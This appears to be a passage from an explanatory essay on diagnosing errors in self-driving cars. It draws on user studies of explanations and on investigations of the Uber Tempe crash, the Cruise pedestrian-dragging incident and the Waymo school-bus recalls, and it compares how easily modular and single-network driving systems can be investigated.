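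The study measures whether people can tell where an agent gets into trouble, not whether they can tell if poor inputs or a poor reward caused it. Someone who knows the game well might be able to infer the cause from the clips, because a frog that stops at every distant car behaves differently from one that refuses to jump. But participants had no opportunity to report what they thought the cause was.

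### Who already knew about the omission

Of these studies, only the one with dog pictures directly compares known and unknown faults. It found that one type of explanation was useful when people had been warned, and that none were useful without a warning. In the other studies, people noticed faults that nobody had told them about, but the material in front of them had already narrowed the search by naming what was missing. CW-Net's display included "Close to cyclist", and the answers for *Frogger* included "river".

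An explanation can also leave something out without giving any sign of it. Someone can notice and question a low number next to "close to cyclist", but, as with MIND, the list doesn't show which concepts are missing. Sokol, Hettiachchi and Sanderson designed an online study with 200 participants that separated the information an explanation communicates from the information it does not present, because it was unclear whether people know what an explanation lacks.

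Designers could make the list much longer by asking drivers in other countries, reading accident reports or using a language model. This would probably catch some omissions, but it would also produce more false alarms. If a display has 200 concepts and each has a 5% chance of being misleading during a given stop, an average of ten will be misleading, and the concept that matters may be hard to pick out. Drivers already needed time to interpret CW-Net's probabilities. An engineer reviewing a recording afterwards could handle a longer list, but would still need some way to decide which concepts to investigate.

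It may be better to use most of that list before anyone drives the car. For each concept, engineers could train one classifier on everything the car's perception system reports and another on the planner's internal activity. If the first classifier can recognise cyclists and the second cannot, information about cyclists has been lost between the perception system's output and the planner's internal activity. The engineers could then check the planner's inputs and training for the reason. In Motional's car, this comparison might have revealed the missing cyclist inputs without a driver, a display or a cyclist. The comparison requires labelled examples of every concept, so someone would have to think of ambulances before it could show that the planner lacks information about them.

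## Accident investigations and other reports from systems in use

Investigators of a real accident cannot choose in advance which fact the controller lacks, and they can rarely run the same situation again. They work from the machine's records, what its builders tell them and any available video. Three cases illustrate how much they can learn from this evidence: the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, and Waymo robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026. The software in all these cars had separate parts rather than a single learned policy, and programmers wrote the rules in at least some of those parts, so it matters which part an explanation covers.

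### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators built a timeline in tenths of a second from recorded data and a playback of the sensor readings, both supplied by Uber.

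The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. She becomes visible in the forward cameras' recordings only about 2 seconds before the impact, so video alone would have misled investigators into thinking she had just stepped out of the dark.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
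| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software predicted each object's path from its previous locations and from a goal typical of objects with its label. A vehicle in a lane was given the goal of continuing along the lane. An object labeled "other" was given no goal, and the software treated its current position as fixed. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history. It therefore kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new object that had never moved, or as a vehicle in the next lane heading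 the same way as the car, neither of which was on a collision course with the car.

A correct label might not have helped immediately, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could still predict a crossing from their measured speed, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB concludes that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and gives this as the reason the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

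Programmed limits also restricted braking in the last seconds. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s³. Within these limits, a car at that speed needs roughly 40 metres to stop. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, the car was about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle, and about 22 metres away when it predicted the collision. The software then delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber called this rule action suppression and had introduced it out of concern about false alarms. After that second, a collision was unavoidable within the limits. In such cases, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

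Almost everything in this explanation is a rule that somebody wrote. The NTSB's description of the system doesn't specify which parts learned from data, but the most likely one is the step that turned sensor readings into labels. The timeline gives only that step's outputs, so it shows the label switching between "vehicle" and "other" several times in about a second, but not why. The training data might have included few people pushing bicycles at night, or the lidar might have returned too few points from the pedestrian at that distance. The timeline is consistent with both causes, which would need different repairs.

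Uber's engineers presumably knew about the omission, since they must have known that people cross roads away from crosswalks. The NTSB criticises the company for managing the *anticipated* risk of such limitations badly. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, but, as with safe visits to a blind spot, those trips showed little about a situation that the cars had rarely or never encountered.

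The investigators also had evidence that the car could have avoided the crash, similar to the evidence Mehta and colleagues get from an independent planner. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement using the car's own emergency braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. The system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have avoided her less often.

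None of this, including the labels, appears in the official "probable cause", which is that the operator was looking at her phone and failed to monitor the road. The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. This is reasonable, because Uber's design relied on the operator in emergencies.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This supports the diagnosis for this scene, but Uber knew the scene in detail when it made the repair, so it is weaker evidence about other scenes, such as one with a person pushing a shopping cart.

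### The second movement in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph. It then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it moved towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph, Smart Cities Dive reports. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. The first impact was fairly easy to explain. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car, and that the other driver had launched her into the taxi's path. It was harder to explain why the taxi moved again.

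According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the software lost the woman's location, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and misjudged where the taxi was. The software classified a frontal impact as a side impact, and it responded to side impacts by pulling over rather than making an emergency stop. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape between two cars, when a stationary taxi would block traffic. The software also failed to register that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

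The woman had dropped out of the lidar's view, but a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. This wasn't state aliasing, because the taxi's inputs included the most important fact and a later step lost it.

Three errors contributed to the accident, and which one counts as "the cause" depends on which the designers could most usefully have prevented. If they had repaired only the impact classifier, the taxi would have stopped in this case. But if a real side collision had left someone under the taxi, the classifier would have been right and the taxi would still have pulled over, dragging that person. To cover both cases, a repair has to make the taxi check for a person underneath before it moves. Finding this broader repair takes more than a second-by-second account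 of one accident, because someone also has to ask which other accidents would end the same way.

Outsiders depend on Cruise for most of this account. According to Koopman's study of the crash (2024), the published report combines a 109-page document by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, largely about who knew and said what, with 86 redacted pages of technical analysis. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

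What investigators have to explain also depends on what they are told. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the second movement in a meeting the next morning, as Cruise acknowledges in its statement. An account that left out that movement contained hardly any error to investigate. According to Fortune (2024), the internal investigation reconstructed nearly every detail except what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that evening.

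### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. The investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), covers an estimated 2,000 vehicles. NHTSA later wrote to Waymo that the car had come out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it.

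Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank but explains the cause elsewhere. The cars had long included a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on to clear the road.

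This explains the error quite well. It describes how two parts, each with a sensible purpose, combined to produce the wrong action. It also rests on a comparison with the old software, which had the same feature without the fault. The investigators in Tempe had no such comparison. An engineer who knows which release introduced a behaviour can limit the search to what changed in that release. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September and says its engineers identified the behaviour in October.

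Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method is learned, though such methods often are, or why it predicted that a waiting car would be in the way of a stationary bus. With the fix, as Waymo describes it, the car no longer prioritizes clearing the road over staying stopped for a school bus. That change could work even if the prediction stays wrong. The change is to the step that engineers can read and write directly. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses but does not describe them.

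Waymo installed the repair between 5 and 17 November 2025. It said the repair made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that November. Some of these cars may not have had the repair yet. If every car had it by 17 November, though, a missing repair can't explain an incident on 1 December, described in a Reuters report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The district concluded that the changes had not solved the problem.

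On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

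Here the car passed the school bus after a worker gave it the wrong answer, and no change to the rule about priority vehicles would have prevented that. To a bystander, it looks the same as the defect in the recall, in which a car stops for a school bus and then drives on too early. The worker was acting as an oracle, but may not have seen the full situation. The NTSB has not said what the worker could see or why the answer was wrong, and it had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March.

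There may be further causes. According to a copy of a Verge report, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was working with the school district to collect data on different lighting patterns and conditions. Such data would be useful if some cars had trouble recognising the signals, which would also be a different fault from the one in the recall.

Most recently, in November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency is examining whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March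 2026.

The repair may have helped even though most incidents came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next six, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had halved. Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

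Still, the regulator was asking for causes a year after Waymo had given one. Most likely, Waymo correctly understood one mechanism, but that mechanism accounted for only some of the incidents. If so, Waymo failed to establish how far the fault extended. If the behaviour continues after a repair removes one mechanism, that is fairly strong evidence that others exist, but finding out this way puts children crossing the road at risk.

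Two later recalls differ somewhat from this pattern. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads, a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. The car detected the water but responded too weakly, so better detection alone would not be the obvious fix. In the other recall, Waymo responded to problems around construction zones by restricting freeway driving until it could identify the root causes. A company can limit the harm from an error before understanding it, as long as it knows roughly where the error happens.

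### Logs of separate parts and of single networks

The Tempe timeline was possible because Uber's software was *modular*. Separate parts of it labelled objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's motion. These parts passed on their results in terms that engineers had defined, so an investigator could read the log of results without knowing how the classifier worked.

Other driving systems use a single network to turn sensor data into steering and braking, or into a planned path. If such a car had hit the woman in Tempe, its record would contain the sensor data, the planned paths and perhaps the network's internal activity, if the company had saved it, but no entries such as "bicycle". Investigators would have to edit the recording, for example by adding a crosswalk, and see whether the same version of the network braked. This could well show that the crosswalk made the difference,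 but it would take much longer than reading a table and would require access to the network.

They could also train a classifier to find "pedestrian" in the network's activity, but Grant and colleagues found with robot policies that a network may not use a fact that its activity contains. Written reasoning cannot simply replace a modular log either, because Manalu and colleagues found that it may have little effect on the path. In a modular system, the program's code links a label to the predicted path, so anyone with the code can check the link.

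A modular system's log also has gaps, because it can contain only the labels that its designers provided, with "other" covering everything else. The modular design also helped cause the crash in Tempe. The sensors had recorded where the woman had been, but the software discarded this when one part passed its results to another. Similarly, the perception system of Motional's test car detected a cyclist for whom the planner had no suitable input. A single network has no such handover and might have kept the record of the woman's movement, but it might also have learned to ignore it, and no log would have shown this. Modular systems probably make more errors where their parts meet, and those errors are the easiest to find.

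Investigators traced the decisive actions in Tempe and San Francisco step by step, and Waymo's engineers described a definite mechanism within weeks of the first known event. A 2016 warning that nobody might ever find out why a driverless car had made a particular error has therefore not proved true in general.

But the warning was about decisions made inside learned networks, and the explanations are least detailed there. The Tempe timeline doesn't show why the labels kept changing, and Waymo's recall report doesn't explain why the new method misjudged the buses. If a single network had driven either car, most of the explanation might have been missing. The three cases show that people can explain errors in cars with modular software, at least down to the level of the modules, but they don't test the warning as it applies to single networks.

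### Which errors get a report

An error normally has to hurt someone or attract attention before anyone investigates it. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. A reader of that list would have had little reason to ask about pedestrians. The labels may have changed in the same way on many earlier trips without consequences, because the person was on the pavement or the car was further away. Readers can't tell from the crash report how often this happened, or therefore how often the fault leads to a crash.

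Whether incidents get attention also depends on local conditions. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms to record passing vehicles. A city without such cameras might have just as many incidents and report none. School Transportation News reports that after the first case, NHTSA inferred that earlier ones were likely from the distance Waymo's cars were covering, about 2 million miles a week, rather than from a count of incidents.

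The companies hold the records that would answer many of these questions, and they decide much of what outsiders learn from them. In another investigation, NHTSA required Waymo to answer a list of questions about a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and two of the answers are blank in the public copy. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the public also cannot see how many school bus incidents NHTSA counted. Without that number and the miles driven before and after November 2025, outsiders cannot calculate whether the software fix reduced the rate of incidents.
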